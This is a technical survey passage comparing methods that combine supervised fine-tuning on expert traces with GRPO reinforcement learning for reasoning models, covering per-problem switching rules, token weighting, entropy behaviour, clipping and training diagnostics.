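In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps on 8,000 problems, once with SFT and once with RL. They sorted 1,000 validation problems by how many of eight attempts the original model got right. RL did better on problems the model had solved at least three times. SFT did better on problems it had never solved, but also made the model fail some problems it could solve before. These results motivate switching by problem, because expert traces were most useful where GRPO has nothing to learn from.

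In an example for comparing the rules, the model generates eight rollouts per problem and gets 0 right on problem A, 3 on problem B and 8 on problem C. Used alone, GRPO learns only from B, where a correct rollout has an advantage of +0.625 and a wrong one has −0.375.

### Imitating only after failure

HPT makes a separate choice for each problem:

```
for each problem:
    write 8 rollouts
    P = share of correct rollouts
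    if P <= threshold:
        loss = SFT loss on the expert trace
    else:
        loss = GRPO loss on the rollouts
```

Lv and colleagues present HPT as one case of a general gradient formula. They set the threshold to 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. With either threshold, problem A gets SFT, problem B gets RL, and problem C leaves the model unchanged. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the rule with a threshold of 0 three months earlier.

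With a threshold of 0, HPT loses no RL signal and is equivalent to running GRPO on every group and adding SFT on the groups where every rollout failed. With a threshold of 2/8, it discards up to two correct rollouts per group and imitates the expert instead.

The switch prevents the two losses from conflicting on a single problem, but they can still conflict within an update. Each batch adds SFT gradients from some problems to RL gradients from others, so their relative size still matters. In HPT's published formulas, the SFT loss averages over the tokens of a trace while the RL loss sums over the tokens of each rollout, so the balance is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

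### How HPT scored

The table gives averages over the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | SFT alone | RL alone | SFT, then RL | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.5 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.9 | 34.0 | not reported | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.6 | not reported | 13.2 | 18.2 |

HPT has the best average on all three models, but the Llama baselines come from the LUFFY paper, so that row compares runs by different groups. On the 7-billion-parameter model, HPT beat LUFFY by 6.9 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. HPT's 6.2-point lead over SFT followed by RL is less certain, because Limozin and colleagues found that published two-stage baselines were too weak.

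Lv and colleagues also compared which MATH-500 problems each model solved. HPT solved 58 that the RL model missed and missed 15 that the RL model solved. The counts against LUFFY were 43 and 16, a net gain of 27 problems, or 5.4 points. Their main results show a difference of only 0.8 points between HPT and LUFFY on the same benchmark, so the counts probably come from a different run or set of samples.

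With up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME and AMC, HPT solved the most problems overall, ahead of SFT alone and RL alone. Without a preset schedule, the share of training that used expert traces started high, fell as the model improved, and settled at a low level. It stayed high for longer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Two ablations on that smaller model tested the design:

| Change to HPT | Average |
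|---|---|
| None (SFT on the expert trace, threshold 0) | 41.9 |
| LUFFY's off-policy RL loss instead of SFT | 38.1 |
| Off-policy RL loss plus SFT with a weight of 0.1 | 40.3 |
| Threshold of 1/8 | 38.7 |
| Threshold of 2/8 | 39.0 |

SFT worked better than LUFFY's loss on the expert data, probably because LUFFY's loss gives little weight to improbable tokens, and traces for problems the model cannot solve are likely to contain many such tokens. The threshold results are harder to interpret, because raising the threshold both adds imitation and removes RL on problems with one or two successes.

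SuperRL provides evidence from other training sets. Liu and colleagues trained on five mathematics datasets and tested each model on seven, which gives 35 comparisons. SuperRL beat RL alone in 24, lost in 10 and tied in one. It also beat SFT followed by RL in 30. Five of the 10 losses to RL came from training on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult problems. This may be because the rule amounts to repeated SFT on the same small dataset when most groups fail and there are few traces. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, SuperRL scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for RL and 38.6% for SFT followed by RL.

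Liu and colleagues also tried using RL only if some rollout had a positive advantage. With GRPO's group average as the baseline, no rollout on problem C has a positive advantage, because all eight are correct. Under this variant, the model would needlessly imitate the expert on a problem it already solves.

### Saving failures for a separate step

ReLIFT, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, keeps the two kinds of update apart. It stores failed problems and trains on them once it has enough:

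```
for each batch:
    write 8 rollouts per problem
    take a GRPO step
    for each problem with 0 correct rollouts:
        add its verified expert trace to the buffer
    if the buffer holds at least 64 traces:
        take one SFT step on 64 of them
```

The SFT step also includes a small entropy bonus so that imitation does not narrow the model's output too much. Problem A contributes nothing at first, then joins an SFT step a little later. Because the method needs traces only for failed problems, a developer could request them from a stronger model or a human during the run. Ma and colleagues suggest that this could happen during the RL update, but their experiments used traces collected in advance.

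On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT averaged 52.6 over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro. LUFFY averaged 50.9, the better of two two-stage runs averaged 50.8, and RL alone, which took less compute, averaged 46.9. On mathematics alone, ReLIFT led the two-stage runs by only about 1 point. ReLIFT used 8,640 traces instead of 46,000, which matters more if traces are expensive. One of the two-stage runs also used 8,640 traces and scored about the same as the one that used all 46,000.

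(The paper's baseline for adding the SFT and RL losses together is not usable. Its average response lengths are identical to those of SFT alone on all six benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.)

The ablations show how sensitive interleaving is to timing and to the choice of problems:

| When SFT takes place | Average |
|---|---|
| When enough failed problems have accumulated (ReLIFT) | 52.6 |
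| Every eighth RL step, with as many traces | 49.1 |
| On ReLIFT's schedule, but with problems the model could sometimes solve | 45.5 |
| After every RL step, on the same batch | 23.8 |

When the model imitated on problems it could sometimes solve, it did slightly worse than with RL alone. When it imitated after every step, it did worse than the untrained model, which scored 31.4. Ma and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflict. If so, putting the two losses in separate steps does not by itself remove the conflict.

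They also varied the threshold and the buffer size together, in shorter runs:

| Problems added to the buffer | Buffer of 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 correct | 41.1 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 45.9 |
| At most 1 of 8 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 49.3 | 47.1 |
| At most 2 of 8 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.1 |

A looser threshold fills the buffer faster, which makes SFT steps more frequent, and a larger buffer makes them less frequent again. Each threshold reached about 49 with the right buffer size, so the frequency of SFT seems to matter more than the exact threshold. HPT has no buffer to compensate, which may partly explain why a higher threshold hurt it.

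### Adding guidance to failed groups

Two methods from 2026 keep RL as the main training signal and give extra help only when a group fails.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, use a teacher model that can score the student's own rollouts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and each token $y_t$ gets the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

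with both probabilities conditioned on the same preceding text. A token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher gets −1.61. Unlike GRPO's advantage, this one differs from token to token and is available even if every answer is wrong. Their method, RSTG, applies it as follows:

```
for each problem:
    write a group of rollouts
    if at least one is correct:
        loss = GRPO loss
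    else:
        w = teacher's success rate on this problem
        loss = w * distillation loss on selected tokens
               + SFT loss on a correct teacher trace
```

Both parts of the last loss share a scaling factor. The selected tokens are those where the student is uncertain or disagrees most with the teacher. The method includes SFT because the teacher gives a negative advantage to most tokens in a failed rollout, which discourages the student's mistakes without showing it a correct solution.

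Before combining distillation with reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues tested distillation alone on 57,000 problems. It worked better on just the 9,000 that the student failed in all eight attempts than on the full set, and best on the 2,000 of those that the teacher solved every time. A group of failed attempts is therefore a better trigger for distillation if the teacher can solve the problem.

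| Student and teacher | GRPO | GRPO plus distillation on every problem | ReLIFT | RSTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by Qwen2.5-14B | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. RSTG led on all three pairs, whereas distillation on every problem either barely helped or made results worse. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so a dataset of finished traces is not enough.

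Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, apply the idea to agents that act over many turns:

```
for each state in the batch:
    sample 8 responses
    loss = GRPO loss
    if the share of correct responses <= threshold:
        loss = loss + weight(step) * SFT loss on the expert's action
```

With the threshold at 0, TSRL differs from HPT mainly in the weight, which declines to zero over the first 100 of 150 steps. The decline mattered a great deal on ALFWorld, where household tasks are carried out through text commands. TSRL succeeded on 80.9% of them, compared with 74.4% for RL alone, but on only 63.5% with a constant weight of 1 and 69.8% with a constant weight of 0.1. HPT improved on RL in mathematics without a decline, so the need for one probably depends on the task. Raising the threshold hurt TSRL too, even though RL stayed on throughout, which suggests that extra imitation can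 be harmful in itself.

Fu and colleagues were mainly interested in forgetting. They took an agent trained on ALFWorld, trained it on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and measured its success on both. They also repeated the experiment in the opposite order.

| Training on the second task | WebShop (new) | ALFWorld (old) | ALFWorld (new) | WebShop (old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 74.4 | 24.2 | 64.3 |
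| RL alone | 70.0 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 60.2 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 58.7 |
| LUFFY | 73.6 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 64.8 |
| TSRL | 74.5 | 75.5 | 85.2 | 68.3 |

TSRL kept more of the old skill than the two-stage pipeline and learned the new one at least as well. Its advantage over LUFFY on the new task was 1 point or less. With a 32-billion-parameter model trained to search the web, the two-stage pipeline scored slightly higher on the target task (14.5% against 13.4% on BrowseComp), but TSRL scored higher on AIME 2025 after this training (18.2% against 11.4%).

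The paper's theorem gives a smaller upper limit on forgetting when the SFT updates are smaller in total. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, which assumes that triggered updates add up to much less than full SFT, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee less forgetting.

### Choosing the type of step, or protecting parameters

SASR chooses between SFT and RL for a whole training step and doesn't count correct rollouts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Step-wise Adaptive Integration of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, use the size of the SFT gradient to estimate how far the model is from the expert data:

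```
warm up with SFT
G_warm = G_last = size of the final SFT gradient
for each step:
    p = G_last / (G_last + gamma * G_warm)
    with probability p:
        take an SFT step
        G_last = size of its gradient
    otherwise:
        take a GRPO step
```

With gamma set to 1, half of the steps use SFT at the start. If the gradient falls to a tenth of its post-warm-up size, the SFT share falls to 9%. Chen and colleagues argue that an abrupt move from SFT to RL makes a model forget basic reasoning, and that the best time to switch differs between datasets. SASR has no fixed switching point, but each step is still entirely SFT or entirely RL.

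The rule treats A, B and C alike. The model learns nothing from an RL step on A, and an SFT step on C trains it to imitate the expert on a problem it already solves. The gradient is also an imperfect measure of distance, since it can be small while the model is still far from the expert. SASR measures the gradient again only after another SFT step, and the wait for one averages 11 steps when $p$ is 9%. Chen and colleagues report gains of 12.45 points over SFT and 15.3 over RL on mathematical tasks, and an average gain of 8 points over fixed combinations on MATH and a set of logic puzzles.

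MIFO addresses what happens after a switch. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that SFT makes much larger parameter changes than RL and can overwrite what RL has learned. Many of the SFT changes are redundant, so restricting them should cost little. In outline:

```
after an RL phase:
    find the parameters that matter most to RL
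    freeze them
    run SFT on processed expert data
```

The freezing does not depend on how many rollouts were correct. Adding it to HPT would not change the choice between SFT and RL for A, B or C. It would only limit which parameters the SFT update on A could change.

### Replacing the switch with a sliding weight

A method can also keep SFT on for most problems and reduce its strength as the model improves. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, multiply the SFT loss by the model's current failure rate:

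```
for each problem:
    write K rollouts
    p = share of correct rollouts
    loss = (1 - p) * SFT loss on the expert trace
```

With eight rollouts, the weights for A, B and C are 1, 0.625 and 0. The weight equals the advantage that a correct expert trace would have over the model's own rollouts, much as in LUFFY. The method never trains on the rollouts, so it needs only a rough estimate of the weight, and Wen and colleagues use two rollouts per problem.

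On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method scored 79.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.4% for SFT and 71.4% for GRPO. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it tied with SFT at 24.2%, far behind GRPO's 36.2%. In an ablation on that small model, the sliding weight beat a hard threshold by 20.7% to 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 0.2 points on MATH-500. Both GPQA-Diamond scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they may mostly reflect how often the model gave a valid answer. The hard threshold stopped SFT only when all four rollouts succeeded, so it differs from HPT's rule, which uses SFT only when all rollouts fail.

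RASFT adds the model's correct solutions to the training data. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, use this rule:

```
for each problem:
    write K rollouts and discard the wrong ones
    z = share of correct rollouts
    expert weight = W_min + (1 - z) * (W_max - W_min)
    weight of each correct rollout = W_r
    scale the weights so that they sum to 1
    loss = weighted SFT loss on the expert trace and correct rollouts
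```

With $W_{\min} = 0.5$, $W_{\max} = 1$ and $W_r = 0.5$, the expert trace gets all of the weight on A, 35% on B and 11% on C. Because the weights always sum to 1, solved problems stay in training, and the model trains mostly on its own solutions to them. Wrong rollouts affect the expert trace's share, but the update never lowers their probability, whereas GRPO would. To save compute, RASFT generates rollouts only for problems where the SFT loss is in a middle range. It also scales each token's loss by the model's probability for that token and limits drift from the original model.

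RASFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 27.7, compared with 25.0 for the best other variant of SFT. Removing the adaptive weight lowered the average to 25.5, and removing the rollouts lowered it to 25.1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT beat the best other variant by only 0.3 points.

### Deciding from eight samples

This table summarizes what each rule does with the three problems, ignoring any penalty for moving away from a reference model.

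| Method | A: 0 of 8 correct | B: 3 of 8 | C: 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | no update | RL | no update |
| HPT and SuperRL | SFT | RL | no update |
| ReLIFT | SFT in a later step | RL | no update |
| RSTG | distillation and SFT | RL | no update |
| TSRL | SFT with a declining weight | RL | no update |
| SASR | SFT or no update, at random | SFT or RL, at random | SFT or no update, at random |
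| HPT with MIFO's freezing | SFT on unfrozen parameters | RL | no update |
| Self-weighted SFT | SFT, weight 1 | SFT, weight 0.625 | no update |
| RASFT (example weights) | expert trace only | 35% expert, 65% own solutions | 11% expert, 89% own solutions |

The number of correct rollouts depends partly on chance. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups, although Fu and colleagues argue that eight failures are unlikely to be bad luck alone. Under HPT, a single success turns imitation off and gets an advantage of +0.875, even if it was a lucky guess.

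| True success rate | Chance of SFT, threshold 0 | Chance of SFT, threshold 2/8 | Average weight, self-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 99% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 43% | 96% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 17% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 6% | 55% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.50 |

A mistaken switch to SFT does little harm at a threshold of 0, because it loses no RL signal. If the threshold is 2/8, HPT imitates the expert more than half the time on problems where the model's success rate is 30%, and loses the RL signal from any successful attempts.

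Because of chance, the hard switch becomes a gradual decline when averaged over many similar problems, as the table shows. The change is still abrupt for any one problem. The usual 500-step run includes each problem only once or twice, so the method chooses between imitation and reinforcement learning just that many times per problem.

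## Weighting expert tokens and keeping training stable

Every hybrid described so far raises the probability of expert tokens, but the weight on each token varies widely. In some experiments, the choice of token weights alone determined whether training improved the model or severely degraded it.

### One formula for every update

Lv and colleagues write the gradient of SFT, GRPO and the hybrids in one form:

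$$\mathrm{grad} = \mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla\pi_\theta .$$

- The stability mask $\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}$ is 0 for tokens that the method leaves out of the update and 1 for the rest. GRPO's clipping works as a mask of this kind.
- The reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number the method divides by. In GRPO, it is the token's probability under the model that wrote the rollout.
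- The advantage $\hat A$ sets the direction and size of the update. SFT in effect uses 1 for every trace.
- The likelihood gradient $\nabla\pi_\theta$ is the change in parameters that raises the token's probability fastest. It is the same in every method.

They derive the formula from a single objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the expert, and conclude that SFT and RL do not intrinsically conflict. That conclusion is too strong, because any two losses can be combined into one objective even if their gradients point in opposite directions. The penalty also leads to plain SFT on the expert tokens, so the reweighted losses below fit the formula but do not follow from the objective. The formula is useful because it makes the methods easy to compare.

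For a token with probability $p$, $\nabla\pi_\theta = p\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Leaving the mask and the advantage aside, the token weight is therefore $p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

- Plain SFT divides by $p$ itself, which gives a weight of 1.
- The uncorrected ratio, which LUFFY's mixed group uses before shaping, divides by 1 and gives $p$.
- LUFFY's policy shaping replaces the ratio $p$ with $f(p) = p/(p+0.1)$. The slope of $f$ is $0.1/(p+0.1)^2$, and multiplying it by $p$ gives the weight.
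- CHORD's second version multiplies the SFT loss by $\varphi = p(1-p)$.
- Trust-region SFT, the imitation loss in TRAPO, divides by $p$ or 0.1, whichever is larger.

| Method | Token weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncorrected ratio | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LUFFY's shaping | $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$ | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
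| CHORD's $\varphi$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Trust-region SFT | $p/\max(p, 0.1)$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A coefficient on the loss can scale a whole row up or down, so the pattern within a row matters more than its absolute values. The weights in LUFFY and CHORD both peak at 0.25, at $p=0.1$ for LUFFY and $p=0.5$ for CHORD. Compared with the uncorrected ratio, LUFFY's shaping raises the weight of tokens below about $p=0.22$ and lowers it for all others. Trust-region SFT differs from plain SFT only below $p=0.1$.

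An implementation of CHORD has to treat the weight $\varphi$ as a constant when computing the gradient. If the gradient also flows through $\varphi$, the update makes every expert token with probability $p$ below about 0.24 even less likely, because shrinking $\varphi$ then improves the objective.

### Entropy jumps and entropy collapse

How much training changes a token's raw score depends on both the token's weight and the probability $p$ the model already gives it. The model converts raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$. The weighted gradient is therefore the weight times $1-p$, which is small for tokens the model already expects.

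The last column shows what the model would learn if it trained on each loss alone, when the expert chooses one continuation 60% of the time and another 40% of the time.

| Method | Push at $p=0.01$ | Push at $p=0.9$ | Result of a 60/40 expert split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.99 | 0.10 | 60/40 |
| Uncorrected ratio | 0.010 | 0.090 | 100/0 |
| LUFFY's shaping | 0.082 | 0.009 | 56/44 |
| CHORD's $\varphi$ | 0.010 | 0.009 | 60/40 |
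| Trust-region SFT | 0.099 | 0.10 | 60/40 |

Plain SFT pushes the unlikely token ten times as hard as the likely one. Most of the update therefore goes to positions where the model gave the expert's token a low probability, and entropy rises. If the model splits its probability 99 to 1 between two tokens and the expert chose the unlikely one, the entropy at that position is 0.06 nats. Once training has raised the expert's token to 20%, the entropy is 0.50 nats. It becomes low again only when the model strongly favours that token.

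Zhang and colleagues found in a 50-step test that entropy rose sharply when they mixed expert data into RL at full weight. Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example, fitting a mixture of two bell curves to an expert distribution with three peaks. Partway through training, the fitted curve put probability in gaps where neither the expert nor the starting model had any, though longer training corrected this. A separate SFT stage leaves time for that correction, but a hybrid uses the partly adapted model to generate the next batch of rollouts. Su and colleagues argue that the misplaced probability then produces repetition and other broken output, which interferes with RL.

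The uncorrected ratio has the opposite problem. It weights the likely token nine times as heavily as the unlikely one, so the model becomes more certain of what it would have written anyway and learns little from expert tokens it considered unlikely. In the same test by Zhang and colleagues, entropy fell far below that of plain RL with this weight. Yan and colleagues saw the same collapse in LUFFY's mixed group without shaping. Accuracy rose quickly at first, well ahead of plain RL, then levelled off and ended at about the same level as plain RL.

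Trust-region SFT avoids both extremes by ignoring the expert's rarest choices. Su and colleagues prove that its best solution drops tokens whose probability under the expert is below a cutoff slightly under 10%, and rescales the rest. If the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the best solution gives them 0.63, 0.37 and 0. The proof covers only the imitation loss, not training that also uses rewards.

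### Comparing token weights

In the TRAPO ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Su and colleagues isolated the effect of the token weight by keeping the same scheme for choosing prefixes and changing only how the model learned from them. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Use of expert prefixes | Average |
|---|---|
| None (RL alone) | 50.4 |
| As a starting point only | 52.7 |
| Plus plain SFT on the prefix | 32.3 |
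| Plus LUFFY's shaped loss on the prefix | 53.6 |
| Plus trust-region SFT on the prefix | 56.6 |

Plain SFT and trust-region SFT treat tokens with $p > 0.1$ identically, so the 24-point difference between them comes from how they handle tokens below that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested several alternatives to CHORD's $\varphi$. For mathematics, they trained for 400 steps, and the table shows the average score across AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The tool-use column shows scores on a function-calling benchmark, with training starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

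| Weight on expert tokens | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| No expert data (RL alone) | 25.0 | 77.1 |
| CHORD's $p(1-p)$ | 29.3 | 78.5 |
| 1 for the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, otherwise 0 | 29.9 | 77.8 |
| Proportional to entropy | 25.6 | 78.0 |
| $p$, with clipping above $p=0.4$ | 27.0 | 75.9 |
| Focal loss, a power of $1-p$ | 14.1 | 73.4 |

Focal loss gives unlikely tokens nearly full weight and likely tokens almost none. It made training unstable and lowered the mathematics score by 11 points, which supports the view that unlikely tokens cause the damage. The two weighting schemes that scored best on mathematics are too close to rank.

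Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison by putting other methods' expert losses into MOER. With its own loss, trust-region SFT scaled by the advantage and a factor of 0.2, MOER averaged 49.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.9 with CHORD's loss, 48.2 with LUFFY's and 46.9 with Prefix-RFT's. Entropy was high with LUFFY's loss, which is consistent with that loss's relatively large weight on unlikely tokens and its tendency to flatten the expert's preferences. Prefix-RFT's loss made entropy collapse because its filter removes most of the low-probability tokens.

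Trust-region SFT ranked first in both papers that tested it, but both papers had built their methods around it. In MOER, the three smooth weighting functions scored within a point of each other, so their exact shape probably matters less than avoiding full weight on very unlikely tokens.

HPT seems to contradict this, since it uses plain SFT and scored well. Its entropy stayed above that of plain RL throughout, and no collapse was reported. One reason may be that it imitates only on problems where every rollout fails. Another may be that, in their formulas, Lv and colleagues average the SFT loss over tokens but sum the RL loss. If the code follows these formulas, each token of a 4,200-token trace has a weight of about 0.0002, hundreds of times smaller than the weight of a token in a rare correct rollout.

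A weight based only on $p$ also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of unlikely token. A model may give the expert's token 1% because it has put 98% on another token, or because it has spread its probability over a hundred tokens. Imitation overrides a strong preference in the first case, while in the second it helps the model choose among tokens it had no strong preference between. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, which may explain why the simple rule of training on the top 5% did so well on mathematics.

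### What LUFFY's ablation supports

Yan and colleagues tested shaping and the removal of clipping on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over the six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Mixed group | 44.4 |
| Mixed group with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixed group with shaping, without clipping | 50.1 |
| Plain RL | 45.5 |
| Plain RL with shaping | 42.0 |
| Plain RL without clipping | 44.9 |

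Shaping added 3.4 points and removing the clip added another 2.3, while neither change helped plain RL. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the expert's signal is necessary. The evidence is reasonable for clipping but weaker for shaping, because a rollout's importance ratio stays near 1, where the slope of $f$ is only 0.083. If they applied the same function to those ratios, it mostly shrank the RL gradient and did little to favour unlikely tokens. The ablation also has no mixed-group run that removes the clip without adding shaping, so the 2.3-point gain may depend on shaping.

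The paper describes "without clipping" as removing the clip on the expert trace in the main text, but on the rollouts in the appendix. Only removing it on the rollouts can have made a difference, because GRPO's clipping never affects the expert trace. The expert's ratio never exceeds 1, so it stays below the upper limit of 1.2, and its advantage is never negative, so the lower limit doesn't apply. The gain must have come from rollout tokens that clipping would have discarded. Clipping was more frequent in LUFFY than in plain RL, probably because expert tokens move the model further between the two gradient steps taken on each batch.

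Yan and colleagues very likely chose LUFFY's shaping constant of 0.1 using the test benchmarks. They tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the best result, 50.1, is exactly LUFFY's main score on the six benchmarks. They name no separate validation set. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score. If all five settings were equally good and results varied by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would exceed the true average by about 1.2 points. They did not run a comparable search for plain RL.

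This doesn't make the whole gain an artefact, since Yan and colleagues kept the constant at 0.1 for three other models and found that LUFFY beat plain RL on all of them. But Zhong and colleagues had to raise it to 0.2 to stabilize LUFFY on programming tasks, which cuts the weight at $p=0.01$ from 0.083 to 0.045.

Yan and colleagues also argue that shaping stabilizes training because the shaped ratio has a lower variance. Their calculation assumes that the ratio averages 1, but with the expert's probability set to 1, that is possible only if the model already predicts every expert token with certainty. Shaping also compresses the ratio's whole range, so a lower variance does not by itself mean a less noisy training signal.

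### Collapses in the MOER reruns

Zhong and colleagues reran five hybrids on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as baselines for MOER. TRAPO collapsed early, and its response length grew explosively. It averaged 2.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.0 for the untrained model.

Su and colleagues had reported a stable run with the same model, in which reward climbed above that of plain RL and entropy fell at first, then settled at a higher level than in plain RL. On the five benchmarks other than AIME 2025, their TRAPO run averaged 56.6, while the rerun averaged 2.3. Ordinary variation between training runs cannot explain such a gap, so the code or settings must differ. Su and colleagues used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, five times LUFFY's, and added a second expert trace for each problem, but neither change obviously explains why their run was more stable.

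Zhong and colleagues blame overly aggressive imitation, because up to four of the eight solutions in a TRAPO group contain expert text. This is plausible given how much weight TRAPO puts on expert tokens. On a problem where every attempt fails, the four prefixes add up to 1.9 complete traces, and each expert token with $p=0.9$ has a weight of 1. LUFFY uses one trace, and the same token has a weight of 0.08 after multiplication by the advantage. TRAPO's total weight on such tokens is therefore about 24 times as large, ignoring any difference in how the code normalizes the losses. MOER uses the same trust-region formula as TRAPO but never gives an expert token a weight above 0.175, and it trained stably.

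However, the same explanation should apply to the original runs, which did not collapse. The rerun also comes from a competing method's paper, whose researchers had less reason to search for settings that would keep TRAPO from collapsing. The rerun is good evidence that TRAPO is hard to reproduce, but not that the published result is wrong.

LUFFY had milder problems. Training became unstable late in the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and collapsed midway on Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B. Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B trained with LUFFY scored well in mathematics, averaging 41.5, but got only 2.7% on ARC-Challenge and 1.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Guessing would give about 25% on either test, and the same model scored 60.7% on MMLU-Pro, so its answers were probably in a format the checker couldn't parse.

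### The case for restoring clipping

Zhong and colleagues attribute LUFFY's instability to the lack of clipping on rollouts. If training on expert data raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 between sampling and the update, the token's importance ratio is 50, and a correct rollout containing it pushes its probability up with 50 times the normal weight. The next gradient step on the same batch can increase the ratio further.

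One stability test varied how many gradient steps the model takes on each batch of rollouts. LUFFY's standard set-up samples rollouts for 128 problems and updates on 64 at a time, giving two steps per batch. Sampling for 64 problems and updating on 16 at a time gives four steps, so the later ones use staler data. With four steps, LUFFY collapsed midway through training as its accuracy fell and its entropy rose sharply. MOER, which uses clipping, remained stable in both settings. The two methods also differ in other ways, but removing clipping from MOER also caused instability.

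Ordinary clipping also failed in MOER, where entropy collapsed with GRPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The upper limit favours tokens that are already likely, because a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit to 1.24 kept entropy in a stable range, but much larger values caused instability again. The effect is surprisingly large, since the change lets the unlikely token reach only 0.0124. The value needs to be retested in any new set-up.

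This may also reconcile the two papers. Yan and colleagues gained 2.3 points by removing a symmetric clip, which may have been suppressing entropy. They trained for 500 steps with fairly fresh rollouts. A slightly looser upper limit might have given them much of the benefit with less risk. CHORD's mathematics runs avoided the problem by sampling new rollouts before every gradient step. The ratio is then always 1 and clipping never applies, but sampling takes more time.

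### What to watch during a run

Most of these failures show up early in four measurements: entropy, response length, reward on each data source, and the share of tokens that clipping removes. The table lists the most likely causes given the experiments above.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy jumps within the first 50 steps or so | Too much weight on unlikely expert tokens | Cap their weight or reduce the imitation coefficient |
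| Entropy falls towards zero and reward levels off | Expert weights proportional to $p$, or a tight upper clipping limit | Shape the weights or raise the upper limit slightly |
| Entropy and response length both climb late in the run | Stale rollouts without clipping | Restore clipping or take fewer gradient steps per batch |
| Responses grow longer than the expert traces | Imitation of length without the reasoning | Reduce imitation and read some samples for repetition |
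| Reward on guided solutions drops towards zero | Training on failed continuations of expert prefixes | Replace failures with the full trace, as MOER does |
| The clipped share rises steadily | The model changes too much between sampling and updating | Lower the learning rate or take fewer steps per batch |

Entropy is easiest to interpret when compared with a plain RL run on the same model. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of plain RL was close to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher and sometimes rose. Higher entropy does not always mean better performance, though. When Zhong and colleagues trained on programming problems, MOER had about half of LUFFY's entropy (0.25 against 0.45) but solved more of the test problems (38.3% against 33.8%).

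It is normal for reward to dip at first, as it did in LUFFY and CHORD before recovering, and for responses to lengthen as a model learns from DeepSeek-R1's traces. In HPT, responses lengthened quickly but stayed well below the 8,192-token limit, and they did not shorten again when imitation faded. By contrast, when Yan and colleagues simply added the SFT and RL losses, responses grew longer than the traces.

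Expert traces are always correct, so they inflate the average reward unless each source has its own curve. A longer prefix can also raise the reward without any improvement in the model, so Su and colleagues leave guided solutions out of their reward and length curves. Zhong and colleagues plot the accuracy of guided and unguided solutions separately and treat the shrinking gap as a sign that the model has absorbed the expert's reasoning. But the gap would shrink anyway, because MOER's prefixes get shorter during training. Measuring the gap on a small set of problems with a fixed prefix length would be a better test.

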